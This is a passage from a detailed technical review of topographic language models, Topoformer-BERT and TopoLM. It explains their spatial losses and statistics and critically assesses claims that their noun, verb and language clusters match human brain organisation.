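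The larger model, Topoformer-BERT, has 16 layers. Like other BERT models, it learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas TopoLM and most current language models predict the next token from the text before it. Binhuraib and colleagues trained it for 12 hours on books and Wikipedia, alongside a non-topographic baseline that also had one attention head. The two scored similarly on the GLUE language benchmark (75.3 and 76.9).

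To measure order in each layer, they recorded activity for 300 random sentences and computed

$$t_{g,d}=r_s(-R_{ij},\,D_{ij}) \quad \text{over pairs with } D_{ij}<d$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activities of two units, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $r_s$ is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. Suppose three pairs of units lie 1, 2 and 3 steps apart. If their correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, similarity always falls with distance and the statistic is 1. Swapping the first two correlations lowers it to 0.5. A random layout gives a value close to 0. Binhuraib and colleagues averaged the statistic over nine values of the maximum distance $d$.

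The statistic resembles the quantity that the TDANN's spatial loss rewards, but Topoformer was not trained to increase it. Its average was above zero in all 16 layers for queries, keys, values and outputs. It was highest for queries and keys and lowest for values, while the baseline showed no discernible organization. Close neighbours respond alike, but most of the effect came from very short distances, so the statistic is weaker evidence for larger regions.

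### Eight linguistic contrasts

Because smoothness alone doesn't show what a map represents, Binhuraib and colleagues tested Topoformer-BERT on eight suites of sentences, each with 38 sentences of one kind and 38 of another.

| Suite | Sentences compared |
|---|---|
| Intactness | Normal sentences and scrambled versions of them |
| Animacy | Sentences about animals and about inanimate objects |
| Concreteness | Sentences about concrete things and about abstract ideas |
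| Visuomotor | Sentences about seeing and about bodily movement |
| Semantic acceptability | Plausible and implausible properties, such as yellow petals on a sunflower or on a peanut |
| Agreement | Plural subjects followed by "are" and by "is" |
| Licensing | Plural subjects followed by "themselves" and by "himself" |
| Garden path | Openings that invite a misreading and openings that do not |

For animacy, concreteness and the visuomotor contrast, they took words mostly from earlier studies and had ChatGPT write a sentence of about ten words around each. They checked that GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the two kinds of sentence about equally well. The last four suites consist of minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single word.

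Each unit's selectivity score is the negative logarithm of the p-value, signed by preferred category. A score of 2 means p = 0.01, and a score of 10 means p = 10⁻¹⁰. In the keys of the last layer, the contrasts of animacy, concreteness and visual or motor meaning all produced smooth regions of strong selectivity. These regions differed between contrasts, so a single layout can represent several distinctions of meaning.

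The minimal pairs gave much weaker results. Binhuraib and colleagues drew those maps on a colour scale running to 2, rather than the 10 used for the others, because the patterns would otherwise have been hard to see. About one unit in a hundred would reach a score of 2 by chance. These chance results tend to cluster on a topographic sheet, because neighbouring units have correlated activity and so share the same sampling noise. A faint cluster on one of these maps is therefore poor evidence of grammatical organization.

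The contrast between meaning and grammar is also harder to interpret than it looks. The animate and inanimate sentences differ in nearly every word, while the grammatical pairs differ in only one, and the analysis averages each unit's activity over all the tokens in a sentence. This averaging will dilute an effect confined to one or two tokens. Topoformer may organise grammar less strongly than meaning, but we can't tell from these test suites, because the smaller differences between the grammatical sentences could also explain the weaker result.

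Binhuraib and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of sentence apart from the whole pattern of activity. Its accuracy was 94 per cent for concreteness and 50 per cent, which is chance, for agreement. These numbers are rough because the test set was a fifth of the 76 sentences, or about 16. For licensing, accuracy was 18 per cent, well below chance. Binhuraib and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because the classifier fits 50 components to about 60 sentences. Minimal pairs probably made it worse. If one sentence of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the first will tend to mislabel the second.

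The same procedure gave similar accuracies for the non-topographic baseline. Both models evidently hold much the same information about these contrasts, but a reader can see where it lies only in Topoformer.

### Small differences on top of a shared pattern

When Binhuraib and colleagues averaged activity over all animate sentences and over all inanimate ones, the two patterns were almost the same across the sheet. Concrete and abstract sentences also gave highly similar patterns. The strong selectivity in the maps comes from small, reliable deviations from a pattern of activity that all the sentences share. A unit that appears strongly selective for animacy can therefore be nearly as active for a sentence about an oven as for one about an antelope. The researchers warn against reading the maps as showing one region that becomes active for animals and another that becomes active for objects.

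The baseline BERT also had this overlap, as did all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a widely available model that turns sentences into vectors. So the spatial constraints didn't cause the overlap, but they didn't remove it either. Binhuraib and colleagues connect it to polysemanticity, the tendency of a single unit to help represent several unrelated concepts, and suggest that methods for separating such concepts might yield maps that are easier to interpret.

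This is a serious difficulty for anyone hoping to remove a capability by deleting a region. Setting the "animate" units to zero would remove nearly as much activity from sentences about objects as from sentences about animals. The damage to other abilities might be smaller than that suggests, because part of the shared pattern could be a fixed baseline for each unit that carries no information about the sentence. An engineer could preserve this baseline by setting each unit to its average instead of to zero. Correlated averages don't show whether the shared activity is a baseline or something many abilities use. Finding out takes a lesion study, which Binhuraib and colleagues didn't run.

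### Comparison with five people's brains

For the brain comparison, Binhuraib and colleagues used fMRI recordings from five people who each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences, one every few seconds. They located each person's language network with a separate localizer and kept voxels with at least a weak preference for sentences over non-words (t above 1). These voxels all came from five left-hemisphere areas, three frontal and two temporal.

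They first tested whether the language network's responses to ordinary sentences have any spatial order. This was not obvious, because the network's areas respond so similarly. They applied the same topography statistic to unsmoothed recordings. In every area, the statistic was higher than it was after shuffling the voxels, although it was low in some areas.

Aligning each brain to a standard template blurs the data slightly, so they also shuffled voxels before that step and found that the blur could not explain the result. They did not rule out blur from the scanner itself, or the effects of pulse and head movement. Motor areas, which served as a control, were also spatially smooth, so this kind of smoothness is not specific to language.

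To relate the brain to the model they used a method called PLS-SVD (partial least squares singular value decomposition). Let $X$ hold the voxel responses and $Y$ the unit activations, with one row per sentence in each. The method factorises their cross-covariance:

$$X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The first column of $U$ gives a weight to every voxel and the first column of $V$ gives a weight to every unit, so that the two weighted sums rise and fall together across sentences as much as possible. Later columns do the same for what remains. Because voxels and units both have positions, the voxel weights can be drawn as a map on the brain and the unit weights as a map on the model's sheet.

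Binhuraib and colleagues computed the weights from 800 sentences and tested them on the other 200. If a component reflects something real about language, its brain score and its model score should also correlate on the new sentences. In the last layer of Topoformer-BERT, the first two components generally passed this test for queries, keys, values and outputs, but later ones mostly didn't. The correlations were modest, at about 0.25 or less. Noise must have lowered them somewhat, since each participant read each sentence only once.

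Two controls suggest that the match is specific to language. Alignment was much weaker with motor areas than with the language network. An untrained Topoformer showed some alignment on the first component, but this alignment varied widely between participants and was not significant. A more conventional analysis, which predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of model units, gave the same ranking.

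None of this depends on where the units are. Shuffling the positions of Topoformer's units would reorder the columns of $Y$ and the weights in $V$ together, so every weighted sum and every alignment score would stay the same. Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found little difference in alignment when they repeated the analysis with the non-topographic BERT. Only the drawings of the weights changed, because the non-topographic model's weights form no meaningful picture on a grid.

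The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than "brain-like topographic organization", the phrase in Topoformer's subtitle. The model and the language network share one or two broad dimensions along which sentences vary, and both lay out their responses with some smoothness. The comparison does not show that the two layouts resemble each other. In the participant whose maps Binhuraib and colleagues show, the third component was spatially organised in both brain and model but not aligned between them, so two smooth maps can represent different things. One could test the layout itself by checking whether properties that lie close together in a person's cortex also lie close together on the model's sheet. The researchers did not attempt this, and they say that neither the model's dimensions nor the brain's were easy to interpret.

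Rathi and colleagues later tested Topoformer-BERT with the sentences and non-words of the standard language localizer. They found some language-selective clusters, but no significant clusters for nouns and verbs. They suspect the noun and verb clusters are missing partly because Topoformer arranges units spatially only inside attention, which mainly tracks relations between tokens, and not in its MLPs, which process each token separately. A spatial loss can be applied to the output of an MLP as easily as to the output of an attention layer, and it doesn't limit a model to one attention head.

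## TopoLM and its correlation loss on every layer

Rathi and colleagues presented TopoLM at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It is a transformer with GPT-2's architecture and one extra term in its training loss. For each layer, this term compares how similarly pairs of units respond with how close together they are. Martin Schrimpf, who heads the laboratory behind the model, told EPFL's news service that the changes were "relatively small". TopoLM is trained on plain text, without any brain data.

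### The loss for one layer

TopoLM has 12 blocks and 24 sheets, two per block, and each sheet is a 28 by 28 grid. Rathi and colleagues compute the loss on a layer's activations after its last matrix, before they are normalised or added to the residual stream.

The closeness of two units depends on how many rows and columns separate them:

$$d_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\max(\text{row gap},\ \text{column gap})}$$

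Because only the larger of the row and column gaps counts, a diagonal neighbour is as close as one that shares an edge. Both have a closeness of 1/2, and units one step further out have 1/3. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) write out this form of the loss step by step in the Topo-Omni paper, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*.

The similarity $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between the activations of the two units over the current training batch. A batch in TopoLM holds 48 passages of 1,024 tokens. If each token counts as one observation, which the TopoLM paper does not spell out, every correlation rests on 49,152 pairs of values. The spatial loss of layer $k$ and the total loss are then

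$$SL_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{corr}(r,d)\big), \qquad L=L_{\text{task}}+2.5\sum_{k=1}^{24}SL_k$$

where $r$ and $d$ list the similarities and closenesses of all pairs, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss. This is the TDANN's spatial loss divided by two, which makes it run from 0 to 1. A layer scores about 0.5 if similarity has no relation to distance, and 1 if similarity rises with distance as regularly as it should fall.

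### Three units by hand

Suppose three units have these activations on four words:

| Unit | run | eat | dog | cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A and B both respond more to the verbs than to the nouns, and they correlate at 0.95. C is uncorrelated with either. Placing the units in a row in the order A, B, C puts the two similar ones side by side, while the order A, C, B separates them:

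| Pair | Similarity | Closeness in A, B, C | Closeness in A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A and C | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B and C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first order, the similarity and closeness columns correlate at 0.5, so the loss is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. In the second, they correlate at −1 because the only similar pair is also the most distant, so the loss is 1.

The better order still has some loss because B is as close to C as to A but resembles only A. Training cannot move the units, so it can reduce this loss only by changing the weights, and through them the activations. If B's activations on the four words became 2, 0, 0 and −2, B would correlate at 0.71 with both neighbours, and the loss would fall to zero. The loss therefore pushes units between two groups to blend the responses of both, which produces gradual maps.

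The original B separated verbs from nouns, but blending removes that distinction because the new B gives "eat" and "dog" the same activation. If the model relied on B for the distinction, losing it would increase the next-token loss, and the spatial weight determines whether the reduction in spatial loss outweighs that increase.

As in the TDANN, the loss depends only on the pattern of the similarities, not their size, which is a weakness. Similarities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0 would give a loss of zero, just as 0.71, 0.71 and 0 do, so a low spatial loss doesn't guarantee that neighbouring units are very similar.

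### Five random neighbourhoods

A full layer has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of units. Rathi and colleagues approximate the loss with a small sample of them, as the TDANN does. For each layer and batch, they pick five neighbourhoods at random, each reaching 5 squares from its centre in every direction. A complete neighbourhood is an 11 by 11 square with 121 units and 7,260 pairs, so five of them contain 36,300 pairs, about 12 per cent of the number in the layer. (Neighbourhoods may overlap, in which case some pairs count twice.) The procedure for one batch is:

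```
for each of the 24 layers:
    A = the layer's output, one row per token, 784 columns
    repeat 5 times:
        choose a random centre on this layer's sheet
        U = all units at most 5 rows and 5 columns away
        r = correlation of the two columns of A, for each pair in U
        d = 1 / (1 + larger of row gap and column gap), same pairs
        loss = (1 - corr(r, d)) / 2
    SL = average of the 5 losses
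total = next-token loss + 2.5 * (sum of SL over the layers)
```

The count of 36,300 assumes that every neighbourhood fits on the sheet, but only 324 of the 784 squares are far enough from the edge to be the centre of a complete one. The TopoLM paper doesn't specify how centres nearer the edge are handled, so anyone reimplementing the model should check the released code. If neighbourhoods are cut off at the edge, the average falls to about 25,400 pairs per layer, and a neighbourhood centred on a corner has only 36 units. If all centres stay within the inner 324 squares, a corner unit belongs to just one possible neighbourhood, while a unit in the middle belongs to 121, so the corners would get very little spatial training.

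Sampling was meant to save computation and to make the model optimise local order without constraining long-distance relations. Two units more than 10 rows or columns apart never share a neighbourhood, so the loss does not directly favour merging two groups of verb units at opposite ends of a sheet. Within a neighbourhood, closeness varies mostly at short range. It falls by 0.17 when the distance increases from 1 step to 2, but by only 0.009 from 9 steps to 10.

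Rathi and colleagues report that neither the size nor the number of neighbourhoods had much effect on task performance or on their measures of topography. A reimplementation can probably use different values without losing the maps.

### Shuffled positions

Unless positions are shuffled between layers, a later layer can reach a low spatial loss by copying an earlier layer's map from the residual stream. When Rathi and colleagues trained a model with identical positions in every layer, verb and noun clusters appeared in the same places from layer to layer.

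TopoLM avoids this by giving each layer its own random arrangement of units before training. Only 2,970 of a sheet's 306,936 pairs are adjacent, so two units that are neighbours in one layer have about a 1 per cent chance of being neighbours in the next. A map copied from one layer to the next therefore has an expected loss close to 0.5.

Rathi and colleagues say they used the shuffle because the brain's hierarchy is quite different from a language model's, and they wanted to abstract away from how signals pass from layer to layer. This is reasonable for a model of cortex, but the unshuffled model might be more interesting to someone who wants to locate and remove a capability, because its verb units form something like a column through all the layers. Rathi and colleagues show the unshuffled model's maps but do not report how well it predicts text.

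### Training and the choice of spatial weight

TopoLM follows the design of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its residual stream has 784 coordinates instead of GPT-2 small's 768, because 784 is a square number. TopoLM also has 16 attention heads instead of 12, presumably because 12 does not divide 784. With GPT-2's vocabulary, these dimensions give roughly 130 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

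| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training text | 10 billion tokens sampled at random from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 |
| Learning rate | 6 × 10⁻⁴, with warm-up and cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |
| Dropout | None |
| Activation function | GELU |
| Stopping rule | Three consecutive rises in validation loss |
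| Hardware | Four Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each, for five days |

The non-topographic baseline is the same model with a spatial weight of 0. When Rathi and colleagues later fine-tuned TopoLM on other language tasks, they kept the spatial loss at the same weight. Without that loss, fine-tuning could have gradually undone the maps.

The spatial term is larger than the next-token loss at first. Each layer's spatial loss starts at about 0.5 because similarity and distance are unrelated, so the 24 layers together contribute 0.5 × 24 × 2.5 = 30. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a next-token loss of about 11. By the end of training, the spatial loss summed over layers was 0.108 on validation text. Multiplied by 2.5, that is 0.27, less than a tenth of the next-token loss at that point.

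The paper describes 0.108 as a sum over layers. If it is, the average layer scores 0.0045, which means that similarity and closeness correlate at 0.99. That would be an extraordinarily good fit. If the figure is instead an average over layers, the correlation is 0.78, which seems more plausible for a model that also has to predict text. A reproduction that gets a larger total may therefore still be correct.

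Rathi and colleagues chose the weight of 2.5 after an extensive search. Lower values produced too little topography, while higher ones impaired task performance and kept the model from developing meaningful representations. The paper gives no numbers for the other values, so it's unclear how narrow the useful range is.

In vision, Margalit and colleagues trained the TDANN at a series of spatial loss weights and found no functional organisation at zero, clear maps at intermediate values and deteriorating maps at high ones. Too much smoothing therefore damages the maps as well as task performance, plausibly because a layer whose units all respond like their neighbours has fewer distinctions left to map.

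The search also affects how to interpret TopoLM's clustering scores. Rathi and colleagues evidently looked at their topographic measures as well as task performance when choosing settings, so strong clustering is partly a result of selection, as it is for the TDANN. This is less of a problem for findings about what the clusters respond to, provided those findings played no part in the choice. Rathi and colleagues don't say whether they did.

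### What a loss can do that local connections cannot

TopoLM leaves the connections between units unrestricted and penalises activity that isn't spatially smooth, whereas Topoformer, by Binhuraib and colleagues, restricts the connections themselves. After training, TopoLM can run as a normal transformer without the units' positions, but Topoformer needs its restricted connections every time it processes a sentence. Topoformer's restrictions hold for any input, while TopoLM learned to be smooth on educational web text and may be less smooth on very different text. Rathi and colleagues regard the two methods as related rather than competing approaches to the same principle of short wiring.

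### What the loss leaves open

The spatial loss does not restrict connections, so an output unit in one corner of an MLP's sheet can receive input from any of the layer's hidden units (3,136 if the MLP has the usual fourfold width). Those hidden units have no positions, and neither do the queries, keys and values inside attention. A patch on an MLP's sheet is therefore a group of output units, not hidden units, and the computation that produces its activity may be spread over the whole layer.

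The loss also doesn't determine where on the sheet anything goes. Rotating the sheet by a quarter turn or reflecting it leaves every distance the same, so each map has at least eight versions with identical loss. The starting weights and the order of the training text presumably determine which version appears. Rathi and colleagues seem to have trained one topographic model and one baseline, whereas Margalit and colleagues trained most of their models from five random starting points. A second TopoLM would probably have its verb clusters in different places, and researchers would have to find them again with a localizer.

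The loss also doesn't specify which distinctions should form clusters. The correlations come from ordinary training text, so common features influence them far more than rare features do. Suppose the activations of two units fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1, except that both rise by 1 on verbs, which make up a fifth of tokens. Their correlation is then 0.14. If both instead rise by 5 on tokens about virology, which make up one in a thousand, their correlation is only 0.02 despite the much stronger response, and the spatial loss does correspondingly little to make them neighbours.

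Most dangerous capabilities concern specialised subjects, so whether rare topics end up in one place matters for removing them. A rare topic might end up in one place if it shares units with something broader, such as scientific vocabulary, but deleting those units would then damage the broader ability too. Rathi and colleagues tested TopoLM on common categories, such as nouns and verbs, so their results don't show what happens to rare topics.

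TopoLM's 24 sheets are not connected. Switching off a patch removes only one layer's contribution to the coordinates in that patch, and the other 23 layers still write to the same coordinates from unrelated places on their own sheets. Rathi and colleagues point out that the lack of shared tissue also limits simulations of electrical stimulation, because a current that should spread through neighbouring tissue stops at the edge of a single layer's map. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider the disconnected sheets a central limitation of earlier topographic models, and built Topo-Omni partly to overcome it.

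## How closely TopoLM's clusters match the human brain

Rathi and colleagues tested TopoLM's maps by giving the model the same sentences and words that earlier fMRI studies used with people. They found clusters for language in general, for nouns and for verbs. Training for both smoothness and next-word prediction can evidently produce meaningful clusters. The results are much weaker evidence that the model's layout resembles the brain's, because the comparisons don't account for where clusters lie and one of the main scores depends heavily on blurring.

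### Clusters that prefer sentences

TopoLM has 18,816 units across its 24 sheets. Testing each for a preference between sentences and non-words at p < 0.05 would pick out about 940 units even if none had a real preference. Rathi and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate across all layers, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the chosen units to 5 per cent. They grew clusters outwards from the most selective units and found several language-selective clusters.

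They then measured how each cluster responded to a separate set of stimuli, taking the average absolute activation of its units as the response.

| Stimuli | Real word meanings | Grammar | Human language areas | TopoLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Strongest response | Strong response |
| Unconnected words | Yes | No | Intermediate | No weaker than sentences |
| Jabberwocky | No | Yes | Intermediate | Weaker than sentences |
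| Non-words | No | No | Weakest | Weaker than sentences |

People's language areas respond more to sentences than to unconnected words, but TopoLM's clusters don't. The non-topographic baseline also failed to reproduce the human pattern, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the failure to transformers in general and not to the spatial loss.

TopoLM's clusters mostly responded like one another, which Rathi and colleagues count as another similarity to the brain. But the spatial loss compares only units within a small neighbourhood of one sheet, so it does not directly make clusters on different sheets respond alike. Their similar responses may come from the transformer itself. One could test this by drawing random groups of language-selective units from the baseline and checking whether their average responses are also similar. Rathi and colleagues report only the baseline's overall response.

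Using the human localizer on a language model also introduces a possible confound. Non-words serve as a control in people because they look much like real words on the page. But a language model's tokenizer usually splits a non-word such as "swarbing" into several fragments, so the model receives more tokens, in unusual combinations. Some units may respond more strongly to sentences only because of this difference.

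### Whether the brain's language areas respond alike

The human finding that TopoLM is supposed to match comes largely from the laboratory of Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) describe a strongly interconnected set of frontal and temporal areas that supports language whether people hear, read or produce it. They write that apparent differences between these areas in how they respond to different stimuli are not reliable, even in well-powered studies. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and non-words under six sets of instructions, and the localizer contrast between the two identified the same voxels under all of them.

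Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) disputed this account in a letter responding to the review, and Fedorenko and colleagues replied. Methods with better timing than fMRI also show differences between areas. *Causal evidence for a coordinated temporal interplay within the language network* describes using magnetic pulses to disrupt brain activity while people listened to sentences. The left posterior temporal cortex mattered during the first 200 milliseconds, the left inferior frontal cortex from 150 to 350, and the posterior temporal cortex again from 300 to 500. An fMRI image would not show this sequence because it sums activity over about two seconds.

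*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports another difference, measured with electrodes inside the skull. In inferior frontal cortex, the front of the superior temporal gyrus and the temporal pole, the later the language model layer, the later the brain activity it predicted best. The correlation between layer and time lag was above 0.9 in the two temporal areas. The middle of the superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex, showed no clear order.

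The most detailed evidence of fine structure comes from Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their temporal receptive windows*. They used electrodes that surgeons had implanted in people with severe epilepsy. Six patients read sentences, unconnected words, Jabberwocky and non-words, and 177 electrodes responded more to sentences than to non-words. Regev and colleagues grouped these electrodes by how their activity changed over the eight words of each item:

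- At 92 electrodes, activity rose slowly throughout a sentence.
- At 67, it rose for about three words and then levelled off.
- At 18, it went up and down with each word.

To interpret these profiles, Regev and colleagues simulated populations that combine information over windows of different lengths. A population with a one-word window reacts to each word separately, while a longer window smooths those reactions into a gradual rise. The best-fitting windows averaged about six, four and one words.

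The one-word and six-word profiles reappeared in a second group of 16 patients, but the four-word profile did not reappear reliably (p = 0.73). The second group saw only sentences and non-words, and the other two conditions seem especially useful for identifying the four-word profile.

Electrodes with four-word and six-word windows were interleaved across frontal and temporal cortex, while those with one-word windows lay mostly towards the back of the temporal lobe. Fedorenko told MIT News, in *Scientists find neurons that process language on different timescales*, that fMRI does not reveal these differences because of the interleaving. Language areas can therefore respond similarly in fMRI even if responses within each area vary considerably. When TopoLM's clusters respond alike, they match the brain as fMRI records it, at a scale too coarse to show this variety.

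Interleaving is compatible with the smoothness principle. MIT News conservatively estimates that each electrode averages the activity of about 200,000 neurons. If neurons with different windows were mixed at random, every electrode would record much the same blend. But many electrodes fitted only one profile, which suggests that neurons with similar windows are close together at that scale.

The electrodes with one-word windows did not reliably distinguish sentences from unconnected words. TopoLM's clusters don't either, so in this respect they look more like that small population than like the language network as a whole. Rathi and colleagues didn't measure time windows in TopoLM, but Deb and colleagues later measured them in TopoNets.

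### Nouns, verbs and the effect of blurring

To compare nouns and verbs, Rathi and colleagues reanalysed fMRI data from Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024), who had scanned 22 sighted and 21 congenitally blind adults for *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*. Participants heard pairs of words and rated how similar their meanings were. The nouns named birds, mammals, natural places and man-made places, and the verbs described light, sounds, hand actions and mouth actions. Each of the eight categories had 18 words, which were combined into 288 noun pairs and 288 verb pairs.

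Rathi and colleagues used only the sighted participants. They calculated a t-value comparing verbs with nouns at 32,492 points on the surface of the left hemisphere. The group map had a Moran's I (the clustering score introduced earlier) of 0.96. They then gave TopoLM the same stimuli and scored its maps with and without readout sampling.

| Map of verbs against nouns | Moran's I before readout sampling | After |
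|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Non-topographic baseline | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer-BERT | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Independent random noise (calculated) | 0 | 0.60 |

In the experiment, "the" preceded every noun and "to" preceded every verb. A model that reads from left to right could use these words to tell nouns from verbs. But when Rathi and colleagues removed them, TopoLM's clusters became more distinct, so the clusters respond to the nouns and verbs themselves.

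The calculated row shows how much readout sampling alone adds. If units have independent noise of equal strength, this filter makes adjacent units correlate at 0.71 and diagonal neighbours at 0.50. A 28 by 28 sheet has about as many diagonal pairs as adjacent ones, so the blurred noise scores about 0.60, which matches the baseline's score after blurring. TopoLM's 0.81 is therefore 0.21 above the score for blurred noise, and its 0.48 before blurring is a fairer indication of how strongly its units cluster.

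The baseline's score of 0.11 before blurring is harder to explain, because units placed at random on a sheet of this size should almost always score within 0.04 of zero. Some order may have entered the baseline's map in a way the TopoLM paper doesn't describe.

Blurring also raises the human score. Hauptman and colleagues smoothed their data over the cortical surface with a filter 6 mm wide at half its height, and neighbouring points on this standard surface are roughly 2 mm apart. Pure noise smoothed this way would score about 0.86, even without the scanner's own blur. TopoLM's filter is narrower relative to the spacing of its units, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.96 doesn't measure how much the model's clustering differs from the brain's.

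Even with matching filters, Moran's I would only compare how strongly two maps cluster. A sheet with one verb region and one noun region can score the same as a sheet with many small patches of each. In vision, Margalit and colleagues also compared the number, size and overlap of clusters in the TDANN with those in people. Rathi and colleagues report no such comparison for nouns and verbs, so their abstract's claim that the clusters "closely match" the brain's organisation goes further than the evidence.

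### A higher score without the selectivity

Topoformer-BERT, whose own brain comparison used different methods, clusters more strongly than TopoLM on this test, both before and after blurring. But only 10.6 per cent of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs. Noise shared by neighbouring units can produce such clusters, as with Topoformer's grammatical contrasts. A high Moran's I alone therefore does not make Topoformer the better model of the brain's noun and verb areas.

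Rathi and colleagues addressed this problem by calculating Moran's I only within "islands" of significant units and averaging over the islands. TopoLM scored 0.52 before blurring and Topoformer scored −0.51, which they describe as dispersion, with unlike values next to each other.

The negative score may reflect small islands. If the calculation uses each island's own mean, three units that all touch one another always score −0.5, whatever their t-values, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average also weights all islands equally, regardless of size, so a few tiny ones could dominate it. Topoformer's shortage of significant units is better evidence against noun and verb clusters than this score.

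It is also unclear why Topoformer lacks them. It differs from TopoLM in the design choices described earlier and was trained on much less text, so Rathi and colleagues call it a baseline and not a control. The comparison therefore can't show that a spatial loss produces more realistic clusters than local connections do.

### Where the noun and verb areas lie

Rathi and colleagues describe noun and verb clusters as fine structure within the language system, but most of the areas that Hauptman and colleagues studied don't fit well into the usual frontal and temporal language network. Their verb area covers the left middle temporal gyrus and neighbouring cortex, which could plausibly be part of that network. Their noun areas are in the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe), the inferior parietal lobule, the lateral inferior temporal cortex and the medial ventral temporal cortex.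 They call these regions a semantic network, which represents what words refer to.

The boundary depends partly on how one defines the language network. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* defines it as a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together in each person. That method adds regions in inferior temporal and posterior cingulate cortex, so some noun-preferring tissue may lie inside the network. Hauptman and colleagues found their areas by comparing nouns with verbs rather than sentences with non-words, so the overlap in their participants is unknown.

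The score of 0.96 doesn't help, because Rathi and colleagues calculated it over the whole left hemisphere, which includes visual and motor cortex as well as the language areas. A more direct comparison would restrict the human map to each participant's language network and the model's map to its language-selective units.

Studies also disagree about how separate nouns and verbs are in the brain. Elli, Lane and Bedny (2019), in *A Double Dissociation in Sensitivity to Verb and Noun Semantics Across Cortical Networks*, had used the same stimuli with 13 people and trained classifiers on their brain activity. The classifiers distinguished types of verb better than types of noun in the middle temporal area, and types of noun better than types of verb in the noun areas. But they were similarly accurate for both in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a classical language area, and their accuracy for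 the non-preferred class was above chance everywhere. An area that responds more to verbs can therefore still hold detailed information about nouns.

*Noun and verb processing in aphasia* compared the location of brain damage with patients' difficulties in producing and understanding nouns and verbs, which were matched for several features of meaning and use. Both depended on wide, shared regions of the left temporal and parietal lobes, while some additional frontal regions were involved only for verbs. We would expect damage to affect nouns and verbs together if the preferences seen in brain scans are differences of degree.

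The pattern extends beyond English and Italian, the languages of much of the earlier work. A meta-analysis, *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes*, found more consistent activity for nouns in left parietal cortex and for verbs in both frontal lobes. It warns against treating this division as purely grammatical, because nouns and verbs also tend to differ in meaning. The nouns that Rathi and colleagues used all name animals or places, and the verbs all describe actions or sensory events, so TopoLM's clusters could also reflect either grammar or subject matter.

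### Concrete and abstract words

Another experiment helps separate the two. Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014), in *Nouns, verbs, objects, actions, and abstractions*, asked 18 people to read single words silently in a scanner. They used 40 words of each kind: concrete nouns ("cheese"), concrete verbs ("peel"), abstract nouns ("clue") and abstract verbs ("glean"). They matched the groups for length, frequency and similarity to other written words.

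Moseley and Pulvermüller found that concrete verbs produced more activity in motor cortex than concrete nouns did (p < 0.03). Some frontal regions taken from an earlier study showed the reverse. Abstract nouns and verbs did not differ reliably in any of the regions they examined. They concluded that the brain separates these words by meaning rather than grammatical class.

TopoLM similarly showed stronger clustering for concrete words than for abstract ones. Before any blurring, its maps of verbs against nouns had a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words. The baseline's scores, 0.11 and 0.12, did not differ significantly.

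This is the most convincing of TopoLM's matches with human data. Both scores come from the same sheets and the same number of words, so blurring, sheet size and the model's general smoothness don't explain the gap. Topoformer, by contrast, scored 0.60 for concrete words and 0.61 for abstract ones, with no significant units in either case, as a smooth sheet would produce from noise.

The result suggests that TopoLM's layout depends more on meaning than on grammatical class. In ratings that Moseley and Pulvermüller collected before scanning, volunteers found concrete nouns much easier to picture than concrete verbs, but abstract nouns and verbs did not differ. In text, the contexts of concrete nouns and verbs presumably also differ more than those of abstract nouns and verbs, which would give TopoLM a larger difference to reflect in its layout.

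TopoLM reproduces the pattern but doesn't support Moseley and Pulvermüller's explanation for it. They think action verbs activate motor cortex because the brain links a word to circuits for performing the action, but TopoLM has no body and learned only from text. Direct experience may not always be necessary in people either. Hauptman and colleagues found that verbs for light, such as "sparkle", produced similar responses in the middle temporal area of blind and sighted participants, though blind people still have many sources of experience that a language model lacks.

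The agreement is also between quite different measurements. Moseley and Pulvermüller compared the amount of activity in a few selected regions, mostly in frontal and motor cortex, and did not measure clustering across the brain. Finding no difference in those regions doesn't imply that a complete map of abstract nouns and verbs would have a low Moran's I.

The two sources of human data also conflict about location. Moseley and Pulvermüller looked for a verb preference at the exact sites that Bedny's group had reported in and around the left temporal lobe, and did not find one. Elli, Hauptman and colleagues, with Bedny as senior researcher, do report a verb area in that part of the brain. TopoLM can match both sources because the tests compare only whether clustering occurs, not where.

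### Brain-Score with and without topography

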